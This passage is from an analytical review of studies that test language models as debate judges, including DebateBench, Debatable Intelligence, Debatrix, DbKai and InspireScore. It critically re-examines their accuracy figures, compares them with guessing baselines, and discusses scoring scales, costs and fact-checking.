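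### Whether the models matched people

Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the models' performance "exceeds humans", but in their results section they claim only that the models match human evaluators. The evidence supports the weaker claim, and only for a particular kind of human evaluator.

The annotators were two of the paper's authors, and the paper doesn't mention any training in adjudication. They judged 75 debates, too few for a safe comparison with the models' 1,500. The appendix allows a fairer comparison because it gives the models' results on the same 75 debates. GPT-4 got 63 right, and the annotators got 58 and 59. GPT-3.5's 79.7% matches 59 out of 74 but no whole number out of 75, so one of its answers was probably unusable. Two equally good judges could easily differ by four or five debates in a sample this small.

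Even if the gap is real, a model could produce it by predicting the average reader's reaction, which is a useful ability but isn't adjudication. A typical voter on debate.org agrees with the majority only about 78% of the time. A judge that always reproduced the average reader's reaction would beat almost any single reader on this test, because a majority cancels out individual quirks. A trained adjudicator who rightly refused to credit an unexplained claim that the audience liked would lose accuracy.

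The comparison between people and models is still fair without close votes, since both had the easier test. But a tournament most needs a good judge for close debates.

### Rankings and scores on DebateBench

DebateBench is a harder test in almost every way. Each debate has four teams and eight speeches, and a trained panel gives the verdict. Tiwari and colleagues ran three models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on its 32 debates. Each model had to rank the four teams, score the eight speeches, and rank the speeches.

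| Task | What the models did | What guessing would score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the four teams | Error of about 1 for all three | 1.25 places per team |
| Score each speech | About 70% of scores within 5 points of the panel's | About 94% for always giving 80 |
| Rank the eight speeches | o1 best, but with a high error | 2.6 places per speech |

**Team rankings.** Tiwari and colleagues define the error as the total number of places by which the four teams are off, but the error of 1 they report must be an average per team. If it were the total, the models would have ranked the teams exactly right in at least half of the debates, and Tiwari and colleagues wouldn't call the best model "considerably unreliable".

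An error of 1 per team is a little better than guessing. A judge who ranked the teams at random in 32 debates would usually average between about 1.07 and 1.43. An error of exactly 1.0 would be unlikely to come from luck alone, but an error of 1.1 rounded to 1 could. Expert judges at the HWS Round Robin may have differed from each other by nearly as much, so some of the models' error might come from debates that experts would also disagree about.

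Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current models can't handle inputs of this size when the task requires detailed reasoning. Their experiment can't show that length caused the error. To test this, they would need to give the same models shorter debates with equally good verdicts, or the same debates without the manual, and see whether the error fell.

**Speaker scores.** The models scored speeches less accurately than a judge who gives every speech 80. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best of the three and GPT-4o the worst. Allowing a wider margin of error doesn't change this. Tiwari and colleagues tried margins from two points to nine, and their chart's scale is marked from 30% to 90%, so even at nine points no model seems to have come close to 100%. Always giving 80 would be right more than 99% of the time at that margin.

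This could mean that the models can't tell a good speech from a bad one, or only that they mark on a different scale. A judge who ordered the speeches perfectly but marked them all well below the panel would also fail this test. If the constant rule's marks were about 3.6 points too low on average, its result would fall from 94% to 70%. Human adjudicators learn the tournament's average score at the start, while a model with only the manual has to guess it. Telling the model the average and spread of the scores would be an easy fix for a difference in scale, and would show which problem the model has.

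**Speaker rankings.** Ranking the speeches avoids the question of scale, and Tiwari and colleagues included it partly as an easier version of scoring. Haiku was best at scoring and o1 was best at ranking, although they had expected a model that scores well to rank well. This would happen if Haiku's scores were closer to 80 but no better ordered. Tiwari and colleagues describe o1's ranking errors as high but show them only in a bar chart without printed values, so it is uncertain how far those errors fell below the 2.6 places expected from a random order.

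The reference ranking is also less reliable than it looks. Panels normally give whole-number scores, and these vary so little that about three pairs of speeches in a typical debate should have the same score. Tiwari and colleagues don't explain how they order tied speeches. If they break ties arbitrarily, even a perfect judge would appear to make some errors.

### Newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that compares a 2026 model's verdicts on whole debates between people with human verdicts. The older models left room for improvement, especially on speaker scores. There may be less room on team rankings, because the panels' own decisions depend partly on who sat on them.

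A related study, *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), had several models score single replies rather than whole debates, on qualities such as truthfulness and relevance. The models often agreed strongly with one another, partly because some belonged to the same family. Estimates of their accuracy based on that agreement didn't reliably match the official scores. Asking several new models who won a debate and counting their votes is therefore a poor substitute for human verdicts.

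Two other projects have some of the materials for testing models as judges of whole debates. *DebateFlow*, a benchmark that the user shippy published on GitHub, asks a model to read a four-speech debate, name the winner and score each side on five dimensions. It has a tool for collecting human judgements but reports no results for any model, and its debates are between language models. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) has 100 six-turn debates between experienced human debaters and Llama 3.1 405B. Five people judged each debate, naming a winner and giving scores on 11 dimensions. A researcher could use these verdicts to measure how often the human judges agree with each other and how often a new model agrees with them.

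## Scoring single speeches on a scale

Judging a debate includes scoring each speech. On DebateBench, the models did this worse than a judge who gives every speech 80, but each speech had only one panel's score. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Debatable Intelligence*, comparing 23 model judges with people on 631 speeches. This test avoids the problem because 15 people scored each speech from 1 to 5.

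### The speeches and the people who marked them

The speeches come from the evaluation of Project Debater, a system that IBM built to debate people live. Each is an opening speech of about 614 words in favor of one of 76 topics, such as "We should ban anonymous posts". Expert human debaters recorded 152 of them, two for each topic, and the researchers used transcripts. The other 479 came from Project Debater and several simpler programs. Some of these programs joined arguments written by people, one picked sentences from existing texts, and one used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write the whole speech.

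The speeches vary a great deal in quality, which makes them easier to rank. A judge can get many pairs right just by noticing that an expert's speech makes more sense than one by GPT-2. Speeches at a tournament are much closer in quality.

Crowd workers rated the speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues called them "experienced" in their June 2025 preprint, but crowd annotators in the version published that November. Project Debater's developers had mixed in control speeches, designed to get low marks, to catch careless raters. Raters scored how far they agreed that "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model judges got almost the same instructions, and were told to imagine sitting in the audience of a competitive debate.

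The raters often disagreed. In a copy of the *Debatable Intelligence* data, Project Debater's speech for mandatory community service has marks from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.87. Two of its raters picked at random would have agreed on its mark only 29% of the time. The speech is also somewhat muddled. At one point it mentions a plea to Senate negotiators not to cut funding for air service to Minnesota communities, which has nothing to do with community service. Eleven of the 15 raters still gave it a 4 or a 5.

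### Two ways to measure agreement

Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. The first asks whether a model could stand in for one of the raters:

1. Find every pair of raters who marked at least 50 of the same speeches.
2. Compute kappa between the two people in each pair, and average the results. This is the human level.
3. Replace one person in each pair with the model and compute kappa between the model and the remaining person on the same speeches. Then put the first person back and replace the other one.
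4. Average the results for the model and compare them with the human level.

They used a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In its simplest form it is

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average distance between the two judges' marks for the same speech, and D_e is the average distance if one judge's marks were shuffled at random among the speeches.

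The second measure uses all 631 speeches and compares the model's marks with the average of the 15 human ones. It is a version of Kendall's tau called tau-c, which suits a comparison between a judge with only five possible marks and an average that can take many values:

τ_c = 2m(P − Q) / (n²(m − 1))

As in the ordinary tau, P is the number of pairs on which the two orders agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. The number of speeches is n, and m is the number of different marks the model uses. Pairs that the model marks equally count towards neither P nor Q.

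A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. This invented example has five speeches, one human and two models. For simplicity, it uses the human's marks for both measures.

| | Speech 1 | Speech 2 | Speech 3 | Speech 4 | Speech 5 | Weighted kappa | Tau-c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | | |
| Model X | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Model Y | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

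Model X ranks the speeches in the same order as the human, but each of its marks is two points lower. Its highest mark is no higher than the human's lowest, so shuffling its marks wouldn't increase their average distance from the human's, and kappa is zero. Model Y puts the first two speeches in the wrong order but uses the same range of marks as the human, so its kappa is much higher.

The same thing happened in the real test, where Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. Sternlicht and colleagues found that models whose scores were spread out like the human scores generally had a higher kappa, even when they ranked the speeches less well. The pattern also appears outside debate. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also had a human-like kappa.

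Which measure matters depends on what the marks are for. If an organiser wants to know which speech was best, tau is more relevant. If a model's marks will be mixed with human ones, as when it replaces one judge on a panel, a model like X would lower the average of every speaker it marked, and kappa reflects this.

### How the models did

**Size.** Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) were consistently poor on both measures. The Qwen-2.5 models, an open family that comes in seven sizes, show the jump most clearly. Sternlicht and colleagues averaged each model's marks for each source of speeches, such as GPT-2 or the human experts, and correlated these averages with the human ones:

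| Qwen-2.5 model | Correlation with human averages by source |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.06 |
| 7 billion | 0.70 |
| 14 billion | 0.86 |
| 32 billion | 0.91 |
| 72 billion | 0.87 |

With only eight sources, the differences between the three largest models mean very little. The jump between 3 and 7 billion parameters is much bigger, and the Llama models also improved at about that size. Sternlicht and colleagues ran open models with more than 8 billion parameters in a compressed form to save computing power, which if anything would have hidden some of the advantage of size. But the threshold is probably specific to these model families, and a small model from 2026 may do better than a small one from 2024.

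Above the threshold, larger models weren't reliably better judges. When Sternlicht and colleagues picked the judge with the highest tau from each model family, they chose GPT-4.1-mini over GPT-4.1 and the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters over the one with 72 billion.

Several models agreed with a single human rater about as well as another human did, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more closely than that. That is impressive for a model with no training on the task, but it's a fairly low bar because single raters are so noisy. The kappa chart's scale is marked only up to 0.4, so agreement between humans can't have been very high.

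Averages are much steadier than single marks. If two raters' marks correlated at 0.3, the averages of two separate groups of 15 raters would correlate at about 0.87, by the standard formula for averaging several raters. A model that can replace one crowd worker may therefore still be a poor replacement for the average of 15.

**Ranking the speeches.** In an appendix on combining several judges, Sternlicht and colleagues place GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in a group with a tau of 0.1 to 0.5, and stronger judges above 0.5. The tau chart is marked up to 0.7 but, unlike the kappa chart, has no bar for humans, so we don't know what a good human judge would score. Comparing each rater with the average of the other 14 would have given a rough estimate.

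OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, ranked the speeches less well than some much weaker models. The smaller o3-mini did best of the three o-series models tested. It isn't clear why. Tau-c gives no credit for pairs with equal marks, so o3 could have scored low by giving most speeches the same mark, without preferring bad speeches to good ones.

Sternlicht and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a justification of one or two sentences before the mark. Most of the larger models improved slightly, and some of the smaller ones got worse. Part of that drop may be a formatting problem, because small models may have failed more often to answer in the required format, and any reply that the researchers' program couldn't read counted as a mark of −1. The improvement might have been larger if the prompt had allowed more room to reason.

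All 23 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. The speeches and their marks are public, as with the debate collections, so newer models may have seen them in training.

### Lower marks and wider gaps

The stronger models gave lower marks than people did, mostly because they were much harsher on speeches that programs had written. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, close to the human raters' average, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, nearly two points lower than the human raters did. The gap was smaller for speeches that programs had assembled from human-written arguments. Other strong models scored speeches similarly.

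The five best judges had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 with the average human marks for each source. A correlation doesn't change if a judge's marks are all lower by the same amount or more stretched out, so it can be high even when those marks are far from the human ones.

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that stronger models are more decisive and so exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches. The other is that each human score averages the marks of 15 people, which smooths out extreme marks and individual biases, while the model is a single judge. I don't think the second explains much. Averaging makes the scores of individual speeches less scattered, but it doesn't change the average for a group of speeches. Individual biases also wouldn't explain why strong models from several companies were all harsher than people on the same kind of speech.

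The crowd may also have been too generous. The raters gave GPT-2's speeches an average of more than 3, although the researchers describe that kind of speech as fluent but possibly weak in argument. They also gave a good score to the speech about air service in Minnesota. An adjudicator is supposed to ignore points that have nothing to do with the motion, and might well have given lower marks than the crowd. If so, some of the models' low scores reflect good judgement and are wrongly counted as errors.

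We can't tell whether models are too harsh by a tournament's standards without adjudicators' marks on the same speeches. The college speeches that Sen and colleagues collected from the North American Universities Debate Championships would be a better test.

In a newer comparison from outside debating, model judges were much less harsh. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, found that three model judges scored answers an average of 0.21 points below three human annotators on a five-point scale. The models' average scores correlated with the humans' average scores at 0.78. *M-GATE* presents this as at least as good as the agreement between human annotators, whose scores correlated at about 0.71 in pairs. But the first figure compares averages of three judges, while the second compares individuals. By the formula above, the average scores of two groups of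 three people who agreed that well in pairs would correlate at about 0.88, so the models were still a little worse than a second human panel would have been.

### Adding up the marks

Some contests decide the winner by adding up the speakers' marks, and a model's marks can be used in the same way. If the model marks every speech too low by the same amount, and both sides give the same number of speeches, the winner stays the same. But the result can change if the model is harsher on weak speeches than on strong ones.

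In another invented example, each side gives three speeches. The model agrees with the adjudicator on every speech worth a 4 or a 5 but gives a 1 to the speech worth a 3. Qwen-2.5-72B did roughly this with speeches by human experts and by GPT-2.

| | Pro's speeches | Pro's total | Con's speeches | Con's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator | 5, 5, 3 | 13 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | Pro |
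| Model | 5, 5, 1 | 11 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | Con |

The model has ranked all six speeches exactly as the adjudicator did, but it still picks the wrong winner. A side with one bad speech suffers most from this, especially a British Parliamentary team, where each speech is half the total.

How often this would happen in real debates is uncertain. The wide gaps appeared mostly for text written by programs, and all the human speeches in the test came from expert debaters, so the test doesn't show whether the models are equally harsh on a weak speech by a student.

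If the model ranks the speeches correctly, the problem is fairly easy to fix. An organiser could take a set of speeches that people have already marked, find the average human mark for each mark the model gave, and replace the model's marks with those averages. In the example, this would turn the model's 1 back into a 3, and Pro would win. The set has to resemble the debates being judged, so a conversion based on GPT-2 speeches wouldn't be much use at a school tournament.

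A five-point scale produces a lot of ties, and converting the marks to another scale can't separate speeches that the model gave the same mark. British Parliamentary scores cluster so closely around 80 that speeches a panel scored 79 and 81 would probably both get a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

A finer scale can reduce agreement between human and model scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the two agreed best on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on a scale of 0 to 10. The study didn't cover debates, but it also found that model judges were less consistent with one another on open-ended questions of quality, and the quality of a speech is one of those. An alternative is to ask the model which of two speeches is better, or who won the debate.

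### Openings without an opponent

The largest limitation of this test is that all the speeches are opening speeches for the topic, and nobody answers them. In Project Debater's 2019 live debate, each side gave a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary, according to IBM Research's *Advances in Debating Technologies* (2021). The 631 speeches correspond to the first of these six speeches, or four minutes out of twenty.

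A judge marking an opening needs to notice whether the arguments are relevant, clear and well supported. Marking a rebuttal requires knowing what the other side said, whether the speaker answered the strongest version of it, and what the speaker left out. A rebuttal that misses the point, like the treaty-law speech in WUDC's assassination example, can look strong to a judge who reads it alone. Sternlicht and colleagues say that judging several turns of a debate remains an open challenge.

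Their single mark also combines relevance, style, accuracy and strength of argument. To see what lay behind the marks, they sorted Llama-3.3-70B's short justifications into recurring points. The most common praise was that a speech was a coherent opening, supported the topic and had strong arguments. The most common complaints were that it lacked a clear and focused argument or persuasive reasoning, or that its points were confusing. These are sensible reasons for marking an opening, and the share of positive reasons for each source matched the marks. But an adjudicator would also ask whether a speech dealt with the other side's case, and that question doesn't arise when the speech has no opponent.

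The same paper reports that model judges preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those by human experts, which raises separate questions about models judging text written by models.

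## Judging speech by speech and dimension by dimension

Liang and colleagues built Debatrix to make a language model judge a debate from notes, as adjudicators do. The model reads one speech at a time, along with its own notes on the earlier speeches. It makes separate passes through the debate to assess arguments, sources and language. This takes more computing than asking a single question about the whole transcript, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better verdicts.

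### The algorithm

Debatrix stores the speeches in a context memory and what the model writes about them in an analysis memory. Three kinds of judge use these memories, and each is a set of prompts to the same model. The speech judge assesses one speech, the debater judge assesses one debater's whole performance, and the winner judge decides the result.

For a single dimension, such as argument, the steps are:

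1. Start with empty memories. Collect what every prompt will need: the motion, the debaters' names, any background notes given to the debaters, and a description of what to look for in this dimension.
2. Take the next speech and add it to the context memory.
3. Show the model this speech and its analyses of all the earlier ones, and have it write an analysis of the new speech.
4. Add this analysis to the analysis memory. The speech judge can also turn it into a comment and a score.
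5. Go back to step 2 until no speeches are left.
6. Show the model all its analyses and have it write one analysis of the whole debate.
7. From that final analysis, the debater judge comments on each debater and scores them, and the winner judge names a winner.

When there are several dimensions, the model does steps 1 to 6 for each one, with a separate memory. It then receives the final analysis and weight for every dimension in another prompt, and uses them to produce an overall ranking and choose one best debater. For British Parliamentary debates, Liang and colleagues added clash as a dimension and weighted it equally with argument, source and language.

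Unlike with label-only prompts, the model writes comments at every stage before a second call turns them into a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict. For British Parliamentary debates, the prompt also includes an explanation of each team's role and an instruction to overlook transcription errors.

The notes could help in a case like WUDC's assassination example, because the model would have a note that the government has accepted the illegality when it reads the later speech on treaty law.

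But by step 6 the model has only its notes, so any argument it left out of them plays no part in the verdict. The algorithm lets the model look up passages from earlier speeches in step 3, but Liang and colleagues switched this off to keep the inputs short. Human note-takers miss things too, though on a panel another judge may have written them down.

Liang and colleagues give an example in which the notes made a difference. In a DebateArt debate on whether the existence of God is impossible, Pro argued that God would have had to appear from nothing. When the model read all the speeches at once, it judged this argument logically structured and gave Pro the argument vote. When it went speech by speech, its notes on the opening speech included the criticism that the premises lacked support. This criticism reappeared in the final analysis, and the model chose Con, as both human voters had. This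 is only one example, selected by Liang and colleagues, but it shows how an early criticism can last until the verdict.

### What it costs

Suppose a debate has N speeches of x tokens each, and each analysis has y tokens. One prompt containing the whole debate has Nx input tokens. Debatrix also reads every speech once, which is another Nx. On top of that, the model rereads one earlier analysis when it gets to the second speech, two at the third and so on, and then rereads all N at the end. This comes to N(N + 1)/2 analyses, so the total for one dimension is

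Nx + y × N(N + 1)/2

A BP-Competition debate has eight speeches (N = 8), and an analysis is about a sixth as long as a speech. If each speech is x tokens long, Debatrix reads about 8x + 36x/6 = 14x tokens per dimension, which is 1.75 times the 8x of a single prompt. Across four dimensions, it reads about seven times as much as a single prompt, or about 106,000 tokens for an average debate of 15,140 tokens. The ratio for one dimension is higher on DebateArt, where an analysis is about half as long as a speech, but it stays under four.

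Liang and colleagues compared this with prices in early 2024, when GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they call ChatGPT. They estimated that running Debatrix on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than asking GPT-4 once. Their formula leaves out output tokens, of which Debatrix produces far more, and the calls that turn comments into scores. If output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens, the ratio of seven rises to about nine, still well below 20.

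The model has to read little at any one time. Its longest input, the eighth speech with seven analyses beside it, is about 4,100 tokens plus instructions, while the whole debate would nearly fill GPT-3.5 Turbo's context window.

### The results, with parts removed

To see which parts of Debatrix matter, Liang and colleagues also tested versions without some of them. One version goes speech by speech but considers all dimensions together. Another splits the dimensions but reads the whole debate at once. A third goes speech by speech and splits the dimensions, but rereads the earlier speeches in full instead of the analyses of them. All ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

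| Judge | DebateArt error, from scores | DebateArt error, winner named directly | BP-Competition, verdicts completed | BP-Competition, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one prompt | 49.99 | 51.16 | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 44.84 | 46.55 | 100% | 34.9% |
| Speech by speech only | 48.61 | 48.71 | 100% | 30.3% |
| Separate dimensions only | 44.91 | 45.01 | 36.4% | 12.1% |
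| Both, rereading full speeches | 44.18 | 44.03 | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| Debatrix | 42.21 | 41.75 | 100% | 51.5% |

The two error columns give the RMSE on DebateArt's overall verdicts. In the first, the predicted winner is the debater with the higher score, and in the second, it is the winner judge's answer. Always answering "tie" gives an RMSE of 48.2.

On DebateArt, Debatrix reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's error from 50.0 to 42.2. Most of the improvement came from judging each dimension separately, which alone lowered the error to 44.9. Judging speech by speech without separating the dimensions gave 48.6, no better than calling every debate a tie. If every judge always named a winner, GPT-3.5 Turbo with one prompt would be right in about 75% of the debates that had one, GPT-4 in 80% and Debatrix in 83%. Debatrix's lead over GPT-4 was statistically significant when the model named the winner directly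 (p = 0.03), but not when the winner was determined from its scores (p = 0.26).

Its verdicts on separate dimensions were worse. Its error was 47.5 on argument, 34.7 on sources and 36.2 on language, compared with 47.2, 28.7 and 29.2 for always answering "tie". This makes it an unreliable guide to, for example, who won on sources. Reading speech by speech did help with argument. Without it, the error on argument was 52.1, and switching that version to GPT-4 only lowered it to 51.1.

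### How much of the gain came from fitting the window

All the DebateArt debates fit into GPT-3.5 Turbo's window, since the longest had 12,337 tokens. The improvement there came from dividing up the work.

The context window explains much more of the gain on BP-Competition. Liang and colleagues ran each judge three times on the 22 debates, for 66 trials. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed nine trials and got none right. Judging speech by speech, it completed all 66 and got 20 right. It improved only because it completed more trials, and its 30.3% accuracy was still below the 43.2% expected from random picks.

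The context window may also account for Debatrix's lead over the version that reread full speeches. That version got 24 of its 44 completed trials right, or 54.5%, slightly better than Debatrix's 51.5% on all 66. The debates it couldn't finish might have been harder, so this doesn't prove that full speeches work better than notes. But these results give no evidence that notes improved the judging, apart from making the debates fit in the window.

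The full speeches easily fit in the context window of a 2026 model, so the notes now mainly save money. Rereading every earlier speech takes about 4.7 times as many input tokens as using one prompt per dimension, while Debatrix takes 1.75 times as many.

Judging each dimension separately raised accuracy from 30.3% for the speech-by-speech version to 51.5% for Debatrix. The context window can't explain this gain, because both systems completed every trial. Liang and colleagues report the difference as significant (p = 0.009), but they must have counted the three runs of each debate as independent. The gap is less than five debates out of 22, and no pattern of results on 22 debates could make a gap of that size so significant.

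GPT-4's context window could fit every debate, but it scored only 34.9%, partly because it always chose a closing team. GPT-4 with a single prompt did better than Debatrix in a looser test on 25 debates from a Catalan tournament, which Liang and colleagues translated with Google Translate. Its weighted F1 score was 0.66, against 0.59 for Debatrix and 0.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is weak evidence too, because all the debates were on the same motion.

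Liang and colleagues never ran the full Debatrix on GPT-4, so their results don't show how much a stronger model gains from dividing the work this way. Later researchers have mostly used Debatrix to rate debating programs, as in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) and *R-Debater* (2025).

### Debatrix against guessing

Debatrix gets 34 of 66 answers right on BP-Competition (51.5%). Random picks would get 28.5 right on average. They would do at least as well as Debatrix between 10% and 20% of the time, depending on how much the three runs differ from one another. Always naming OO would get 48 right.

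A fairer test accounts for how often each judge picked each team. OO won 16 of the 22 debates, so a judge who picks OO 21 times will be right about 15 times even if its picks are unrelated to what was said. Adding the same calculation for the other teams gives the number of debates each judge would get right from its mix of picks alone.

| Judge | Right answers | Expected from its mix of picks | Difference |
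|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 23 of 66 | 18.9 | 4.1 |
| Both, rereading full speeches | 24 of 44 completed | 19.8 | 4.2 |
| Debatrix | 34 of 66 | 30.1 | 3.9 |

The three judges are almost equal on this measure. Debatrix got 11 more right than GPT-4, but nearly all of that gain came from naming OO more often and CO less often. It deserves some credit for this, because OO did win most often, and a judge who follows the debate should notice. But Debatrix was no better than GPT-4 at telling which debates a given team had won.

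### DbKai: comparing issues instead of marks

Nakae and colleagues started from a complaint about Debatrix's output. In one debate about reliance on the dollar, Debatrix gave OG 8 for argument and CG 9, but described both teams' cases as complete, coherent and logically sound. A reader can't tell why CG got the extra point. Adjudicators instead ask which issues mattered, which claims survived the replies, and how the teams compare on those.

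Their system, DbKai, changes Debatrix in three ways:

- **Dimensions.** DbKai uses issues, clash and consistency. The clash judge assesses how effective the replies were on the main points of disagreement. The consistency judge checks whether a team's speeches fit together.
- **Shared notes.** The issue judge reads what the other two have written, and then assesses how sound and how important each issue has become as the debate goes on. In Debatrix, the dimensions stay apart until the end.
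- **Decision.** The winner judge compares the teams on the soundness and importance of their issues and doesn't add up marks.

These dimensions are closer to what WUDC asks for. Debatrix gives language and source half the weight in a British Parliamentary debate, although adjudicators don't score style separately. In a debate about putting an international body in charge of water, Debatrix correctly ranked the two government teams highest, but it faulted the opposition teams partly for lacking empirical evidence, which is odd to expect from speakers who had only fifteen minutes to prepare.

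Nakae and colleagues needed to change only 68 lines of Debatrix's code and rewrite the prompts, which run to about 2,300 words. They tested DbKai on the same 22 debates, three times each, with the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Rule or judge | Right answers out of 66 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 28.5 on average | 43.2% |
| Debatrix with DbKai's dimensions | 32 | 48.5% |
| Debatrix | 34 | 51.5% |
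| DbKai | 46 | 69.7% |
| Always OO | 48 | 72.7% |

DbKai's result is very unlikely to be random guessing. Even if its three runs gave identical verdicts, leaving only 22 separate trials, random picks would score this high only about 1% of the time. Always naming OO would still have scored slightly higher. Nakae and colleagues don't report how often DbKai named each team, so we can't tell whether a preference for OO raised its score. But that preference would have to be extreme to explain the whole result. A judge who named OO half the time without reading anything would score about 53%, and reaching 69.7% would take more than nine OO picks out of ten, so DbKai was probably doing some real judging.

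The size of its advantage over Debatrix is less certain. It leads by 12 trials, or four debates per run, and a different set of 22 debates could easily change that margin. Nakae and colleagues also don't mention using separate debates to develop the prompts. If they adjusted the prompts after seeing results on these 22, the 69.7% is too high.

It's also hard to say which change helped. Nakae and colleagues credit the shared notes, because Debatrix did slightly worse when they gave it their dimensions without the sharing. But DbKai also changes how the winner judge decides, and they didn't test either change on its own. They describe Debatrix as adding up weighted scores to find the winner, but Liang and colleagues did this only for DebateArt. For British Parliamentary debates, Liang and colleagues had the model name the winner directly, since the scores often ended in a tie. So the decision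 step may have changed less than Nakae and colleagues thought.

They conclude that DbKai has room to improve because it's below 80%, their figure for agreement among judges at the world championship. A better comparison would be how often a single expert's first choice is among the winning teams. At the HWS Round Robin, experts' initial rankings differed from their panel's final ranking on an average of 1.8 of the six pairs of teams. If the disagreements follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which each additional reversed pair makes a ranking less likely by the same factor, an expert's first choice would be the panel's winner about half the time and one of its top two about 77% of the time. Over six debates with one winner and 16 with two, an expert would pick a winning team about 69% of the time.

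This estimate is rough. The round robin's experts were compared with panels they sat on, which raises their agreement, and knockout debates may be closer than the ones they judged. But the estimate suggests that DbKai is about as good as a single expert on this test, if its result holds up on other debates. Nakae and colleagues designed the system so that other models could replace GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it seems that no one has tested it with a newer one.

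### Following the clash in other ways

DbKai's approach may not need several judges. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a single prompt that takes the model through a debate clash by clash. For each clash, the model must quote both sides, check the logic and evidence, and track how the arguments developed. It then decides how much each argument matters to the whole debate. This is close to what DbKai does, and a model with a long context window can do it in one call. Testing both methods on the same debates with the same recent model would show whether DbKai's separate judges still help.

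Researchers can also measure clash directly. In *Structural Analysis of Rebuttals to Evaluate Argumentative Interaction in Parliamentary Debates*, Fukui and Nakamura (2025) collected 20 English parliamentary debates containing 679 rebuttals. Four features of how the rebuttals connect to one another moderately predicted how much the teams interacted, as assessed with the help of experts and a language model. Features like these could help check whether a model's notes on clash match the debaters' actual replies.

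*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses formal argumentation theory to study clash. It represents each debate as a graph, often branching, whose arguments attack or support one another. A set of rules called Quantitative Argumentation Debate semantics then gives the reference answer without a human verdict. This method can test whether a model follows the structure of a debate, but not whether it weighs the arguments as an adjudicator would, since an argument's place in the graph doesn't settle how much it matters to the motion.

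### Checking facts and logic

In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) developed InspireScore, which has a model score each side on four subjective dimensions and two that they call objective. The subjective ones are emotional appeal, clarity, the arrangement of the argument and relevance to the topic. The model gives each of these a mark between 0 and 1 in every round, and the dimension's score is the average over the rounds.

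To score **fact authenticity**, a model splits a side's speeches into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported.

To score **logical validity**, a model translates the arguments into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if... then". The model then applies rules of inference to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The score is the share of conclusions that do.

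Wang and colleagues average all six dimensions to get their overall scores, so facts and logic together make up a third of each score.

On DebateArt, InspireScore had an error of 35.4, compared with 42.2 for Debatrix. If both always named a winner, InspireScore would be right in about 88% of the debates that had one and Debatrix in 83%, a difference of five debates. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the other judges but used Liang and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the model behind InspireScore may have been newer. They also don't report InspireScore's results on DebateArt without the checks of fact and logic, so we can't tell whether the checks helped.

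Three people with debating experience rated both sides of debates on 100 topics, in which a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters argued against itself. Across the 200 sides, the correlation with the average human rating was 0.64 for InspireScore, 0.39 for Debatrix and 0.11 for GPT-4o. Part of InspireScore's lead comes from the design of the test, because the human raters used the same six dimensions as InspireScore, while Debatrix uses different ones.

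The two objective dimensions agreed least with the human ratings, with correlations of 0.34 for logic and 0.23 for facts, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the subjective ones. Wang and colleagues take the low correlations to mean that the dimensions measure distinct things. The correlations could also be low because the checks are noisy, or because people don't judge debates by counting true statements.

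### Whether adjudicators would accept the checks

An adjudicator who looked up the debaters' claims would break WUDC's rule that a believable argument counts until another team rebuts it. In Public Forum, an American format with two debaters on each side, judges are to be "non-interventional" and assess the arguments the debaters make, according to the ballot quoted in CUSD80's *Public Forum Debate Judging*. If one side cites a false but believable statistic and nobody challenges it, an adjudicator should normally let it count. Under InspireScore, the side that used it loses marks, and its opponents are not penalized for failing to notice.

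The scoring formula also wrongly weights all claims equally. Suppose Pro makes nine true minor claims and one false central claim, while Con makes three true important claims and one false minor one. Pro gets 0.9 for facts and Con gets 0.75, even though Pro's case fails without its central claim. An adjudicator who did accept fact checks would first ask which claim the case depended on.

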